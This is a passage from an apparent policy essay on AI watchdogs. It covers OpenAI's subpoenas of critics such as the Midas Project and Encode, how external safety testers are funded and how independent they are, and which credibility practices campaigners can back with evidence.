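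OpenAI was defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit and suspected that Musk or other rivals were paying its critics. In May, its lawyers had told California's attorney general that powerful detractors had "sponsored a false narrative" for commercial gain, Obsolete reported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had subpoenaed Encode because of its brief in Musk's case. He said the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing.

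Asking about funding was legitimate. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and people deciding whether to believe a critic may want to know who funds them. But OpenAI asked for much more. It asked the Midas Project to identify all its donors and say how much each had given and when. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI also demanded the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI asked Encode for documents about SB 53. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's possible funding of the groups was relevant to the lawsuit.

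The groups denied the connection. Johnston pointed to public filings showing that the Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. He said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Not For Private Gain, another critic of the restructuring, had said in May that it had received no money from OpenAI's competitors.

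A judge soon became uneasy about how much evidence OpenAI was seeking. On 29 August, the court blocked further demands about Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and Meta's possible role in it until later in the case (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). OpenAI still subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute on 2 October, having subpoenaed its president in August. By that month, Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. The jury that rejected Musk's lawsuit in 2026 decided only that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not address who funded OpenAI's critics.

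The subpoenas were costly even for groups that handed over little. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. A legal bill of $20,000 would take more than a quarter of the Midas Project's annual revenue. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

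The greatest danger was probably to sources. The Midas Project had spoken confidentially to former OpenAI employees for The OpenAI Files, and it held private information about people who had signed its open letter. Former employees have good reason not to talk to a watchdog if they think it may have to give their names to the company they left.

The subpoenas also drew criticism from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his career at risk. But the attention distracted from the campaign. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that people were discussing the subpoenas instead of the restructuring.

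The recipients saw the subpoenas as intimidation. OpenAI's lawyers may also have asked for as much as they could, as lawyers often do, without thinking much about the groups' size. A narrower request about Musk's money would have served the company's stated purpose nearly as well. The Midas Project still accused OpenAI twice in 2026 of breaking SB 53. We don't know how many other groups decided not to criticise OpenAI after seeing what happened to those that did.

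### Insiders, outsiders and who pays them

Insiders know things that outsiders can't find out, such as the testing incidents that OpenAI allegedly left out of its public disclosures. But insiders sign confidentiality agreements, and many own shares that could lose value if they criticize the company. Those who leave can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date and some join competitors. Staff who aren't sure what they may tell an outside tester also have a strong reason to say less, and a company could address this by publishing clear rules.

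Outsiders like the Midas Project can publish what they want, but they often have to guess what happened inside a company. Their claims are most convincing when readers can check them against public documents, as with the missing risk tiers in OpenAI's system cards. Their claims about motives and internal decisions are weaker. A campaign can use an insider's account to decide where to look and public documents to prove the point.

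Outside testers can learn some of what insiders know without joining the company, but they depend on its permission and sometimes its money. The Future of Life Institute says payment from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limits the independence of the two companies' external testing. It also found that other companies disclosed too little about whether testers were free to publish. A tester may soften a report to get the next contract, but if testers refused all payment, only rich organisations might be able to do the work.

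Removing company money doesn't guarantee good ratings. Companies pay the credit agencies that rate them, and those agencies' ratings agree almost perfectly. ESG ratings, which investors pay for, disagree far more. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, though, since credit agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. For AI testing, who pays probably matters less than whether the company can choose the questions, edit the report or stop its publication. Companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the testers.

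Independent watchdogs also have donors, who may have strong views or own shares in a competitor. Publishing a list of large donors would answer questions like OpenAI's before anyone asked them. But some donors would stop giving if a powerful company could see their names. A watchdog could protect them by publishing only the size of each large donation and whether the donor has a financial interest in an AI company.

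### Practices with and without evidence behind them

Zhang's experiment gives watchdogs a good reason to stay out of elections. The research on ESG ratings supports publishing every indicator behind a score, because readers can then see whether two raters disagree about a company or only about how to measure it.

Good evidence also supports showing companies a draft and inviting replies, though mainly as a way to make the record more accurate. When Stanford's researchers did this in 2025, companies corrected or added to many of their entries. Nobody measured whether readers trusted the final scores more. Campaigners should set a firm deadline for replies so that companies can't use the process to delay publication.

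The case for linking to original documents rests on a few examples and common sense. OpenAI conceded much more after Vox published the company's exit papers than it had after Vox's first story, but its staff were already angry by then. Links should help most with readers who distrust the campaigners, because those readers can check the claims themselves. But campaigners have to remove details that could identify a source.

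The case for publishing corrections rests only on judgement. A correction shows readers that a group checks its work, but also that it made a mistake. Greenpeace's apology over the Brent Spar doesn't show which effect matters more for credibility, because Shell had already given in when Greenpeace apologised. But companies have good reason to look for mistakes, and a group that corrects its own is harder to accuse of hiding them. The Future of Life Institute could start a public list of corrections, with OpenAI's grade as the first entry.

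Researchers could test several of these practices by showing people the same true finding about a company and randomly varying whether it comes with a link, the company's reply or a correction. Legislators' staff and AI engineers would be more useful participants than the general public, but harder to recruit.

Recording improvements is also mostly a matter of judgement. In theory, a company has less reason to improve if a watchdog reports only its failures. The July 2026 Index lists recent progress for six companies but none for xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral. xAI had updated its safety framework since the previous edition, and reviewers credited it with "some useful threat modeling". Mentioning this in the summary would not have changed xAI's F but would have given its safety staff something to show their managers.
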